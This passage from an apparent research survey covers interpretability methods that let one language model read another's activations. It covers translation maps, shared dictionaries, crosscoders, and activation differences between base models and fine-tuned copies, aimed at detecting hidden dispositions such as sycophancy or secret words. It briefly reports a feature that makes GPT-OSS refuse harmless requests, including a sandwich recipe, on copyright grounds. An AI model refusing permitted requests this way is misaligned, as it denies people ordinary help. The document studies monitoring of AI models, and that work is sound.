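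Lan and colleagues then used two measures to check whether the matched features had similar geometric relations in both models. For example, if the directions for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model, they should be close in the other. SVCCA reduces each set of directions to its main components, finds the linear combinations that correlate best between the models, and averages the correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every pair of features in each model and checks whether ranking the pairs by distance gives a similar order in both.

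A middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B share much of the structure that a linear map can align. SVCCA, which measures this, was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired the same features at random. The distances between features agree far less. RSA, which compares those distances, was only 0.195, though random pairing gave almost zero. The Llama models had an SVCCA of 0.3 at a late layer. In general, middle layers matched best and early layers worst.

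Lan and colleagues also compared features that respond to particular groups of words. This table gives the SVCCA scores for one pair of layers in each comparison, with the score for random pairings in brackets:

| Concept | Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M | Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.11) |
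| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |
| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |

The random scores are higher for concepts with few features. In the Pythia comparison, emotions had only 24 features while time had 228, so part of the 0.83 score for emotions comes from the group's small size. The Gemma result for countries, which had 21 features, was not statistically significant.

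Beating random pairs is a low bar, since even two SAEs trained on the same model match imperfectly. The 20% that Lan and colleagues kept can't be compared directly with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found within Pythia-160M, because Lan and colleagues' filters also remove good matches, such as two features that both respond to commas. Lan and colleagues' supplementary tests include comparisons of SAEs within one model, but their main significance tests use random pairs. The main tests show that some features correspond, but they don't measure how much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences between the models.

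The filters also favour features with an obvious connection to particular words. A feature for deception or a long-term plan might be active in many texts that have no word in common. The method would discard such a feature even if two models shared it, so the results reveal little about the features most relevant to a model's goals.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) compares four less closely related models, Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. These models split text differently, so the researchers aligned the text at points where all four had read the same characters. When they trained one dictionary on all four models, its features correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as the best matches between separate SAEs. Joint training encourages such correlations, so part of the increase may come from the method. The result still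 suggests that matching separate SAEs underestimates what the models have in common.

Wang and colleagues (2024) compared features in a transformer and in Mamba, a language model that carries information forward in a fixed-size state instead of using attention. According to Ognev and colleagues, this study also matched features by their activations and found only partial correspondences. The two architectures may still share some features, and disagreement between SAEs trained with different random seeds could account for some of the missing matches.

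Wang and colleagues also compared the circuits that the two models use for induction, in which a model copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Mamba has no attention heads, so it can't use exactly the same components as a transformer. A reader could recognise the same overall computation in both models, but would have to look for different parts in each.

### Whether similarity falls with distance

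For language models, the scores that Koepke and colleagues report do not fall steeply from one family to another. They generated detailed captions for photographs in the ImageNet collection and used RSA to compare how models order the distances between them. Some of their comparisons were:

| Models compared | What the score measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B and 13B | Same nearest neighbour | 0.59 to 0.62 |
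| Six language models, across families | Order of distances within one class of images | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Vision models in one family | Order of distances | About 0.95 |
| DINOv2 and DINOv3, two generations of vision model | Order of distances | About 0.82 |
| DINOv2 and OpenLlama 3B | Order of distances | 0.55 |

Only the last three rows are roughly comparable. In these, similarity falls with distance, and the biggest drop is between vision and language. The six language models agree closely, even on fine distinctions between images of the same class. Agreement is lower on the original Wikipedia captions, which are short and often uninformative. A pair of language models from different families scored 0.75 on these, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 for language models on detailed captions of the same images. A reader that tested its similarity to a target on only one kind of text could badly misjudge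 how similar they are.

CKA would make the gap between vision and language look much smaller. Koepke and colleagues found that the three strongest directions in DINOv2 and OpenLlama 3B accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. The RSA score was 0.75 with only those three directions and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. For a pair of language models, adding the rest reduced the score by just 0.003. Language models are therefore similar in the weaker directions too, at least for descriptions of photographs.

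These comparisons can't show whether architecture, data or scale matters most, because model families usually differ in all three. Language models from different families also tend to use the transformer design and train on a large amount of the same public text, so either could explain their close agreement.

Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models that all used the vision transformer architecture. The vision models trained on images together with captions were more similar to language models than the others were, and fine-tuning them to classify images reduced the similarity. Training data and objectives can therefore change measured similarity a great deal when the architecture stays the same, but this comparison didn't test the effect of changing the architecture.

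Lan and colleagues' concept scores give a weaker hint about scale. The two Pythia models were trained on the same text, but one is more than twice the size of the other. The two Gemma models are similar in size but come from different generations. The Pythia pair scored higher on five of the six concepts, as one would expect if sharing data mattered more than sharing size. But the Pythia SAEs also differ from the Gemma SAEs in size and training, which could explain the result equally well.

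## Translating between models and sharing one dictionary

Similarity scores show that language models from different families arrange texts in much the same way, but they don't show which direction in the target corresponds to which direction in the reader. The reader needs that correspondence to use its own probes on the target. If it has a copy of the target's weights, it can run both models on the same texts, pair the activations, and fit a map from one set to the other.

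### Fitting a map

In the French example from the beginning, two texts are enough. The French statement gives (1, 0) in the target and (0, 1) in the reader. The English question gives (0, 1) in the target and (−1, 0) in the reader. Only one matrix sends both target activations to their partners:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is the quarter turn. It also sends (1, 1), the target's activation for the French question, to (−1, 1), so the reader's French probe now gives the right result for a text that was not used in the fitting.

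No matrix fits every pair of real activations exactly, so researchers look for the one with the smallest total error:

$$\min_{W,b}\ \sum_i \|W t_i + b - r_i\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2$$

Here $t_i$ and $r_i$ are the target's and the reader's activations for text $i$, and $b$ is a constant shift. The last term keeps the entries of $W$ small, which makes the map less likely to fit noise.

When models have different tokenizers, their activations are comparable only at points in a text where both tokenizers have a boundary. If one model splits "unreadable" into "un" and "readable" and another into "unread" and "able", the only such point is the end of the word. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) therefore used only points where every source model's tokenizer has a boundary. At least 99.8% of these points were also boundaries for each new model they checked.

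Researchers first used such maps to join networks. In model stitching, a small trained connector feeds the lower layers of one network into the upper layers of another. According to *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026), Bansal and colleagues argued in 2021 that stitching shows whether two representations can be used interchangeably, whereas CKA compares only their geometry. Moschella and colleagues (2023) introduced relative representations, which describe a text by how similar its activation is to those of a shared set of anchor texts. Like CKA, this description is unaffected by rotation. Jha and colleagues' vec2vec (2025) aligns text embeddings (single vectors for whole texts) without paired data.

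More recent work moves interpretability tools between language models. Chen and colleagues (2025) used linear maps to transfer SAE features between models of different sizes, and Oozeer and colleagues (2025) transferred interventions that make a model behave more safely. Each map connects only one pair of models.

### One adapter pair per model

Translating in both directions between every pair of 16 models would take 240 maps. Kim and colleagues' Universal Activation Bus needs only 16 pairs of adapters, because every model connects to one common space with 3,072 dimensions. Each model $m$ has an encoder $E_m$ into this space and a decoder $D_m$ out of it. To translate an activation $h$ from model $m$ to model $n$, the bus computes

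$$D_n\big(E_m(h)\big)$$

The encoder first rescales the activation's coordinates and reduces the correlations between them. It then applies a linear adapter specific to the model, followed by a small network that all the models share. The decoder does roughly the reverse.

Kim and colleagues trained the bus on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B, which come from four developers. They used activations from halfway through each model and minimised the sum of three losses:

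$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{self}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}$$

The first is the error after mapping an activation into the common space and back to its own model. The second is the error after mapping it to another model, compared with that model's own activation for the same text. The third pulls different models' codes for the same text together and pushes their codes for different texts apart.

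The researchers then froze the bus and added OLMo-2-7B by training only its two adapters. The adapters learned to match the average of the four original models' codes for each text and to recover OLMo's own activations. After training on 10,000 matched positions, a search among 3,600 candidates for the code nearest to OLMo's found the same text in another model 99.6% of the time. With 3,000 positions, the figure was about 89%.

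A translation could lose most of the content of OLMo's activation and still pass this test, because picking one text out of 3,600 takes about 12 bits of information and the activation has 4,096 numbers. Sending OLMo's activations into the common space and back recovered only 73% of their variance. For Qwen3-14B, which Kim and colleagues added later, it recovered 59%, even though retrieval accuracy was at least 99.9%. Both models' activations have more dimensions than the common space, which probably explains part of the loss. Retrieval was worse on texts from outside the training data. When the candidates included many similar texts, OLMo's nearest match was correct only 61% to 69% of the time.

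### Models that did not connect

All these results come from models that had already passed a screening test. Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map between each candidate and Llama-3.2-3B, using 40,000 matched positions, and checked how often it found the right text among 4,096 new ones. They kept candidates that scored above 50%:

| Candidate | Right text found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 99.6% | Keep |
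| Falcon3-3B | 99.3% | Keep |
| OLMo-2-7B | 98.9% | Keep |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.6% | Keep |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 4.7% | Reject |
| Mistral-7B | 2.6% | Reject |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.7% | Reject |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0% | Reject |
| Apertus-8B | 0.1% | Reject |

No candidate was close to the threshold, and the same models passed when Qwen replaced Llama as the reference. Kim and colleagues do not explain why the others failed. The models that passed come from different developers, as do those that failed, so a shared developer does not explain the difference.

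Different tokenizers could explain some of the failures. Gorbett and Jana measured how often two tokenizers produce the same token at the same position. Qwen's tokenizer matched Llama 3's on 92.5% of tokens, but Gemma 3's on 23% and Mistral-7B's on 15%. Apertus fits this explanation less well, since its tokenizer matched Qwen's on 67% of tokens, and Gorbett and Jana connected the two models at their last layers.

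Results also depend on the method. Ognev and colleagues built a shared dictionary for four models, including a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Their method explained 82% of the variance in Gemma's activations, while an ordinary crosscoder trained on the same models explained only 23%, compared with 68% to 69% for the other three. A reader whose first attempt at translation fails should therefore try another method or layer before concluding that the target represents things differently.

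A model can pass the screening with a retrieval score above 98% and still match its partner only loosely. For the four models that Kim and colleagues kept, the linear map explained only 35% to 44% of the variance in the activations it was predicting. The full bus does more than this map.

### Using one model's tools on another

Kim and colleagues trained probes on common-space codes from the four original models and applied them unchanged to OLMo. The average AUROC was 0.959, nearly as high as the 0.966 on the four models themselves. Probes trained separately on each model's own activations scored 0.963, so translation barely reduced performance.

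However, some of these probes had an easy task. To train a probe, the researchers need texts that have a property and texts that lack it. For some properties, the two groups came from completely different datasets:

| Property | Texts with the property | Texts without it | AUROC on OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Toxic online comments | News articles | 1.000 |
| Mathematics | School maths problems | Exam questions on other subjects | 1.000 |
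| Sentiment | Positive sentences | Negative sentences from the same dataset | 0.968 |
| Emotion | Angry messages | Joyful messages from the same dataset | 0.863 |

A toxicity probe could get a perfect score here by recognising news articles, so the emotion result better indicates how well a finer distinction survives. All nine probes detect properties of the text the model is reading rather than dispositions of the model, such as a tendency to deceive.

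The researchers also trained one SAE on the common space. For the same text, the 32 most active features in one model typically included about 24 of the 32 most active in another. The overlap was just as large for OLMo, even though the researchers had not trained the SAE on it. According to Kim and colleagues, the shared SAE keeps 94% to 99% of the usefulness of separate SAEs. That percentage is generous because its worst case is replacing the activation with zeros. Replacing activations with the shared SAE's reconstructions increased the models' prediction error two to six times as much as using reconstructions from separate SAEs.

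They also reused a natural language autoencoder (NLA) made for Qwen2.5-7B. They translated other models' activations into that model's space and had the NLA describe them. A simple text classifier, trained only on descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's own activations, then guessed which of the nine properties each description was about. It was right 95.3% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and between 84.9% and 94.4% of the time for the other models. Since an NLA starts as a copy of its target model, this also compares how well a model describes its own activations with how well it describes those of other models.

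OLMo scored lowest, almost entirely because of sentiment, where the classifier was right only 6% of the time. The sentiment probe worked well on OLMo, so the information was probably in the common space and was lost later, during decoding or description.

The descriptions were more reliable about themes than about details, as in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work. For one passage, the NLA described a health article about cancer and a prevention trial when given Qwen2.5-7B's own activation. It described an article about ageing and cancer when given Llama's activation, one about prostate-cancer imaging when given SmolLM2's, and one about cancer and diet when given OLMo's.

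### Translated states follow the receiving model

Kim and colleagues also tested whether one model can continue another's computation. They took the activation halfway through model A's layers, at the last token of a text, and translated it for model B. They then replaced B's own activation with the translated one and used B's upper layers to predict the next token.

The combined model's prediction matched B's own prediction between 72% and 88% of the time. On their own, A and B agreed on 59% to 67% of tokens, and the combined model agreed with A about that often. In one example, the model was asked which AI it was. Llama on its own claimed to be human. When Qwen's upper layers received Llama's translated state, the combined model answered that it was Qwen.

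Kim and colleagues conclude that a translated state carries the content of the text, while the receiving model's upper layers determine how it is used. One limitation is that they replaced only the last token's activation, so B could still use its own activations for all the earlier tokens.

The training method may also explain part of the result. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}}$ is lowest when the translation of A's activation is identical to B's own activation for that text. Suppose that A, the target, tends to flatter users and B, the reader, doesn't. After a user makes a false claim, A's activation might represent an intention to agree, while B's represents an intention to correct the claim. If the training texts include many such cases, the best map turns A's intention to agree into B's intention to correct, so the translated activation would no longer show the target's flattery.

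The map at the start of this section has the same problem because it also treats every difference between the two models as an error. Rare differences should affect the map less, since they contribute little to the total error. A reader interested in another model's goals should therefore also examine the part of the target's activations that the map fails to predict.

### Reading the last layer

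Gorbett and Jana ran one model through all its layers, mapped its final activation into a second model's space, and used the second model's output matrix to choose the next token. This time the answers depended mostly on the first model. On 100 multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-8B scored 58% and Gemma-3-270M scored 22% on their own. Accuracy was 49% when Llama's activations went through Gemma's output matrix, and 20% when Gemma's went through Llama's. By the last layer, the first model has already computed its answer, and the output matrix only converts that answer into a token.

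The researchers then had combined models write replies to everyday requests, which AI judges scored out of ten. Across 23 pairs in which both models were reasonably large, the quality of the text correlated strongly with how often the two tokenizers matched ($r = 0.898$). Some of the pairs were:

| First model | Output matrix from | Matching tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 4.68 |
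| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | 92.5% | 4.47 |
| Mistral-Nemo | Mistral-7B | 15% | 1.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | 15% | 1.13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | 100% | 1.83 |

Llama-3-8B scored 7.05 on its own, so even the best combinations lost a lot of quality. Being from the same family made little difference. Qwen worked almost as well with Llama's output matrix as with a larger Qwen's, while two Mistral models with different tokenizers failed when combined. The small Llama also failed with the larger one, although they split text identically. Tokenizer differences don't fully explain the results, since Mistral-Nemo's activations worked with Qwen2.5-14B's output matrix (4.13) but the reverse combination failed (1.86).

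How capable the mapped model is seems to matter as well. *Right Tool, Right Job*, a 2026 study of small French language models, used 194 pairs of translated words to map a French model's word embeddings onto GPT-2's with a rotation or reflection. For 48 new words, the nearest GPT-2 embedding was the correct translation 69% of the time. The rate was 25% for an English model with the same architecture as the French one, which had trained on far more text but had not learned grammar. The researchers conclude that alignment depends on grammatical competence and not on architecture, though this is a single comparison.

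Gorbett and Jana also tried their method on earlier layers, mapping between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was zero at all three depths. They take this as evidence that models are compatible only in the last layer or two. But they sent these mid-layer activations directly to the output matrix, skipping the layers that normally process them first. The target model's own mid-layer activations would probably do badly in this test too. Kim and colleagues' translations at the halfway point worked much better because the receiving model's upper layers processed them.

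### A close match that didn't work

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, studied Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, two closely related models with the same general design, tokenizer and training text. They fitted a linear map from a layer two thirds of the way through the smaller model to the corresponding layer of the larger one. The translated activations pointed in almost the same direction as the real ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97.

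They then had the larger model answer 396 questions that require combining several facts, and inserted translated activations while it processed each question:

| What the larger model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Its own activations | 8.8% |
| Its own, plus a small translated vector | 9.3% |
| Translated activations | 0.3% |
| Translated activations, rescaled to normal length | 0.8% |
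| Translated activations from the wrong question | 0.6% |
| Random vectors of normal length | 0% |

The half-point gain from adding a small vector could be due to chance. Replacing the activations made the model almost useless, and correcting their length hardly helped. Activations from the right question did no better than those from the wrong question, so nothing specific to the question seems to have survived in usable form. The high cosine similarity may partly reflect components shared by all of the model's activations.

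It's hard to say why this failed when Kim and colleagues' translations between unrelated models worked. Zhang and Xin replaced the activations for the whole question, while Kim and colleagues replaced only the last activation. The Pythia models are also much smaller, and the larger one could answer fewer than one question in ten on its own. Zhang and Xin claim only that a close match between activations doesn't make them usable in another model, not that such transfers are impossible. A reader that only probes a translated activation needs less than this, since it doesn't have to continue the computation.

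### One dictionary for several families

Kim and colleagues aligned the models, then trained an SAE. Ognev and colleagues trained a shared dictionary directly on the activations of Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a dictionary entry has to represent the same feature in all four.

During half of the training, the method combines scores from all four models to select which dictionary entries are active for a piece of text. It rescales the scores so that a model with large activations doesn't determine the selection by itself. During the other half, the selection uses only the scores from one randomly chosen model. Without this single-model selection, the dictionary might work only when all four models are running, which would be inconvenient for someone studying a single target model.

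The shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in activations when one model selected at a time. SAEs trained separately for each model explained 83.1%, so the shared dictionary retained 96.6% of their performance.

Ognev and colleagues then froze the dictionary and added new models by training only an encoder and decoder for each. Qwen3.5-2B replaces ordinary attention with an alternative that needs less compute in three of every four blocks, yet the dictionary explained 97% as much of its variance as a dedicated SAE did. Architecture seems to matter little here, although one of the original four models was also a Qwen, and similar training data may have helped. Hunyuan-1.8B, from a developer that made none of the original four, did slightly better with the shared dictionary than with its own SAE.

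The feature descriptions also largely carried over between models. The researchers kept descriptions that reached a clarity score of 0.9 in at least one model, and these averaged 0.85 across all four, but only 17% of the features had a description that clear. One feature responded to positive judgements in two languages in every model, so not all features in the dictionary are tied to particular words.

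The models may use a shared feature differently. Ognev and colleagues scored how each feature relates to a model's input and to its output. Across pairs of models, the input and output scores had average correlations of 0.52 and 0.48. Steering the same feature moved all four models towards the same concept, but the side effects on their fluency differed. A reader could use a shared dictionary to name what it finds in a target, but would still have to work out what the target does with it. The evidence is also limited to small models with little post-training and a dictionary trained only on English educational text.

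### Features that only one model has

A shared dictionary favours features that help to reconstruct several models at once, but a reader looking for unusual goals may care most about the features that only the target has. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, set out to find these. In a crosscoder, each feature $i$ has a decoder direction in each of two models, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$. The usual way to find features exclusive to model A is to compare the lengths of the two directions:

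$$R_i^A = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

A value of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, and a value of 1 means that only A uses it. In an ordinary crosscoder trained on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the 500 most Llama-specific features averaged only 0.89. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model. Features in one model's part can't help to reconstruct the other model's activations. In simulations with known answers, this version found more of the exclusive features but usually produced more false positives too.

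The researchers first checked that the shared part of the dictionary aligned the two models. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found without the crosscoder, and looked for the shared features most similar to it. They then combined those features' Qwen directions into a single direction. Adding it to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way. This is some of the best evidence in this area that a disposition can have corresponding directions in two unrelated models.

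They then examined the exclusive features. One in Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it answered with propaganda when they strengthened the feature and more truthfully when they suppressed it. A feature in Llama made it assert American superiority. They also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B and found a difference they hadn't known about, a feature that makes GPT-OSS refuse requests on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

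To check that a feature was exclusive to one model, they trained a separate linear map between the models, carried the feature's direction across, and compared its effects in both. All of these features got the highest possible exclusivity score, meaning the translated direction did not have the same effect in the other model. The other model may still have the concept. Llama, for example, may contain accurate information about the Party's positions without having a single direction that shifts its answers toward them.

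Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs. The Party feature appeared in all five crosscoders the researchers trained on Llama and Qwen, the American one in four, and narrower features about Taiwan or Hong Kong in two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screen, followed by steering and other tests. Training a crosscoder also needs much more data than fitting a map. Theirs trained on 100 million pairs of activations, while Kim and colleagues used 10,000 matched positions to connect OLMo to the bus.

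## Reading fine-tuned copies of a shared base model

Fine-tuned copies of one base model may be readable without the translator that unrelated models need. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's finished weights, so a direction that represents French in the base model may still represent French in the copy. If it does, a model reading the copy can use its own probes and dictionaries directly. It can also subtract one model's weights from the other's to isolate what the later training changed.

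### Subtracting one model from another

A reader can subtract either the weights or the activations:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}, \qquad \delta(x) = h_{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_{\text{base}}(x)$$

The weight difference $\Delta W$ needs only the two files. The activation difference $\delta(x)$ requires running both models on the same text $x$.

Weight differences have a simple form when developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap kind of fine-tuning that freezes the base weights and learns a small addition to each matrix. In the smallest version, called rank one, the addition is the product of two vectors:

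$$\Delta W = b\,a^\top, \qquad \Delta W\,h = b\,(a\cdot h)$$

The layer adds the vector $b$ to its output, scaled by how strongly its input $h$ points along the vector $a$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the change takes up 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Suppose that a model's three coordinates stand for French, question and cats, and that fine-tuning has made it represent cats whenever the text is a question. This corresponds to $a = (0, 1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 0, 0.5)$:

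| Text | Base model | Fine-tuned copy | Activation difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| French statement | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| English question | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) |
| French question | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) |

The weight difference contains both the condition and its effect, while the activation difference shows only the effect, and only for texts that meet the condition. A reader that compared activations only on French statements, which don't meet the condition, would conclude that the two models were the same.

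Subtraction fails if the models have different coordinates. In the two-number example at the start, where the models differ by a quarter turn, subtracting the reader's activations from the target's gives (1, −1) for the French statement and (1, 1) for the English question. Both differences should be zero, because the two models represent the same things. A translator would align the coordinates, but it could also erase real differences.

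### Tools carried from parent to child

Fine-tuning could still move a model's coordinates, so researchers have tested whether tools made for one model still work on its relatives. In an early test, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a middle layer of Mistral-7B and another on the same layer of its chat version. They then swapped the two. The last column shows how much the model's prediction error rose when they replaced its activations with the SAE's reconstructions:

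| SAE trained on | Used on | Variance explained | Added prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 68.1% | 0.12 |
| Chat model | Chat model | 69.2% | 0.08 |
| Base model | Chat model | 60.9% | 0.10 |
| Chat model | Base model | 52.6% | 0.28 |

The base model's SAE worked almost as well on the chat model as the chat model's own SAE, at least when measured by the error it added. The chat model's SAE transferred clearly less well to the base model. Both SAEs did worse on the chat model's replies, but the gap between them stayed small. The base model's SAE explained 49.7% of the variance there, and the chat model's explained 54.4%.

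These figures exclude the fewer than 1% of activations that are far larger than the rest, which mostly occur at the start of a text or at a line break. With those included, the base model's SAE explained only 32.2% of the variance in the chat model. Kissane and colleagues then trained it on 5 million more tokens, which raised the figure to 65.4%. Training the chat model's own SAE from scratch had taken 800 million tokens, so starting from the base model's SAE took less than 1% as much data.

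The transfer failed for Gemma v1 2B, whose chat training had changed the weights unusually heavily. A follow-up, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, also found that success depends on the model and how it was fine-tuned. It adds that some features may carry over even when the SAE as a whole reconstructs the new activations poorly.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) take much more compute to train than SAEs, so reusing them would save more. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for four open models to fine-tuned copies of those models. Each model had 20 copies, lightly trained with LoRA to play the word game Taboo. Each copy gives hints about one secret word but never says it.

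They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations. Their activation shift is

$$\frac{\|N(h_{\text{tuned}}) - N(h_{\text{orig}})\|^2}{\text{average of } \|N(h_{\text{orig}}) - \bar a\|^2 \text{ over neutral prompts}}$$

where $N$ rescales a vector to a fixed length and $\bar a$ is the original model's average rescaled activation. A shift of 1 means that fine-tuning moved an activation about as far as activations for ordinary prompts typically spread. The table gives the median shift and the average change in the share of variance that the NLA explains, so −0.05 means a loss of five percentage points:

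| Model | Shift, neutral prompts | Change in NLA fit | Shift, prompts about the secret | Change in NLA fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.10 | +0.05 | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.10 | +0.05 | 0.52 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.18 | −0.08 | 0.72 | −0.31 |

For three of the four models, the parent's NLA lost little or nothing. Where its score rose, it doesn't necessarily suit the copy better than the parent. The researchers measured every reconstruction error against the spread of the parent's activations, so a copy whose activations vary less could score higher for that reason alone.

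The fit worsened most on prompts about the secret word, where a reader would most want it to hold. Activations moved about three to five times as far on these prompts as on neutral ones, and the large loss for Llama occurred on them. However, Llama's NLA had explained more variance to begin with, and even after the loss it did about as well as Qwen's NLA did on the original Qwen.

### How much fine-tuning is too much

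Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested two relatives of Qwen2.5-7B. One had received a single pass of light training to make its conversation sound more human, and the NLA worked as well on it as before. The NLA was useless on the other, Qwen2.5-Coder, whose developers had trained the Qwen2.5 base model on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, including a large amount of code.

The NLA was made for the instruction-trained Qwen2.5. That model and Qwen2.5-Coder come from the same base model but went through separate instruction training. They share an architecture, a developer and all of the base model's pretraining, but this common ancestry doesn't guarantee that tools will transfer.

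Light LoRA training usually does little harm to the fit, while training on trillions of further tokens can ruin it. None of these studies measured the decline step by step between these extremes, for example by applying one NLA to a series of checkpoints. The amount of training also doesn't reliably predict the harm, since ordinary chat training was enough to make the SAEs for Gemma v1 2B fail.

The size of the activation shift predicts the drop in an NLA's explained variance much better for some models than for others. Explained variance fell by 0.28 per unit of shift for Llama's NLA and by 0.08 to 0.10 for the Gemma NLAs, while Qwen showed no relationship. A reader with both parts of the NLA can instead check the fit directly by turning the copy's activations into words and back and measuring the error.

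A low reconstruction error still doesn't show that the words describe what fine-tuning changed. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* with twelve Taboo models, made by fine-tuning copies of the same four base models to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". They used the base models' verbalizers without further training, and the explanations named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

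To rule out the possibility that a verbalizer had guessed the word from hints in the conversation, the researchers compared positions where the text was identical for all three copies of a base model and contained none of the words. At these positions, explanations named the copy's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word no more than 2.8% of the time. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

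Kim and colleagues transferred an NLA between unrelated model families, but they tested only for properties of the text. The Taboo verbalizers provide stronger evidence about reading a model because they recovered a secret word that fine-tuning had put into it, and they did not need a translator. However, a single word is a simple target, and other researchers question how much NLA text reveals beyond the model's input.

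### What the difference between two models reveals

Verbalizers learn to describe whole activations, so they might not be able to describe the difference between two. Blasi Núñez and colleagues first tested this with word analogies. They took the activation for "woman", added the one for "king", subtracted the one for "man", and looked for "queen" in the verbalizer's text. Across about 30,000 such combinations, the text included the right word 80% to 87% of the time when the activations came from the words themselves. It almost never included the subtracted word.

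When each original model's activations were subtracted from those of its Taboo copies, the resulting text named the secret word for most copies. The clearest signals came from tokens before the user's message, including the standard markers and instructions that open a conversation, so a reader could find the word before asking the copy anything.

Some of the successes were spurious. For Qwen, 40% of the descriptions of copies with other secrets also mentioned "book", so finding that word in the description of the copy that hid it is weak evidence of success. A reader can detect this problem by comparing several fine-tuned copies of the same parent.

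Further training on differences also helped. The researchers rewarded Qwen's verbalizer for naming the secrets of six copies, then tested it on seven others. It named the right word in 35.8% of descriptions, up from 9.2%. The same training raised the rate for Gemma-3-12B only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) subtracted activations without training a verbalizer. They ran a base model and its fine-tuned copy on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the activation differences at each of the first five tokens. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, so averaging should have cancelled most of the variation between texts and left whatever the fine-tuning had added to the activations on every text.

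They read these average differences in two ways. First, they inserted them into a prompt that makes a model repeat a token, and recorded which tokens it produced. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, the most likely tokens included "culinary" and the Korean words for art and science. Second, they added the differences to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. A model trained to express a love of cats, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, began writing about "cozy cat coffee".

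To test how useful this was, the researchers gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5. The agent had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning for 33 models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Most of them had learned false facts, while others had learned to give harmful advice, play Taboo or love cats. Some agents could also send prompts to both the base model and the copy. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5:

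| What the agent had | Prompts allowed | Found the broad purpose (2 or higher) | Found specific details (4 or higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Conversation only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The comparison shows that access to the models' internals helped a great deal, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from their shared lineage. Measuring that would require another agent with access to the activations of the fine-tuned model and an unrelated model.

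Reading a fine-tuned model doesn't require the exact model it was fine-tuned from. For ten of the models, Minder and colleagues subtracted the activations of the original base model instead of those of the chat model that was fine-tuned. The difference therefore also included the effects of all the chat training, but the agent's grades were about the same.

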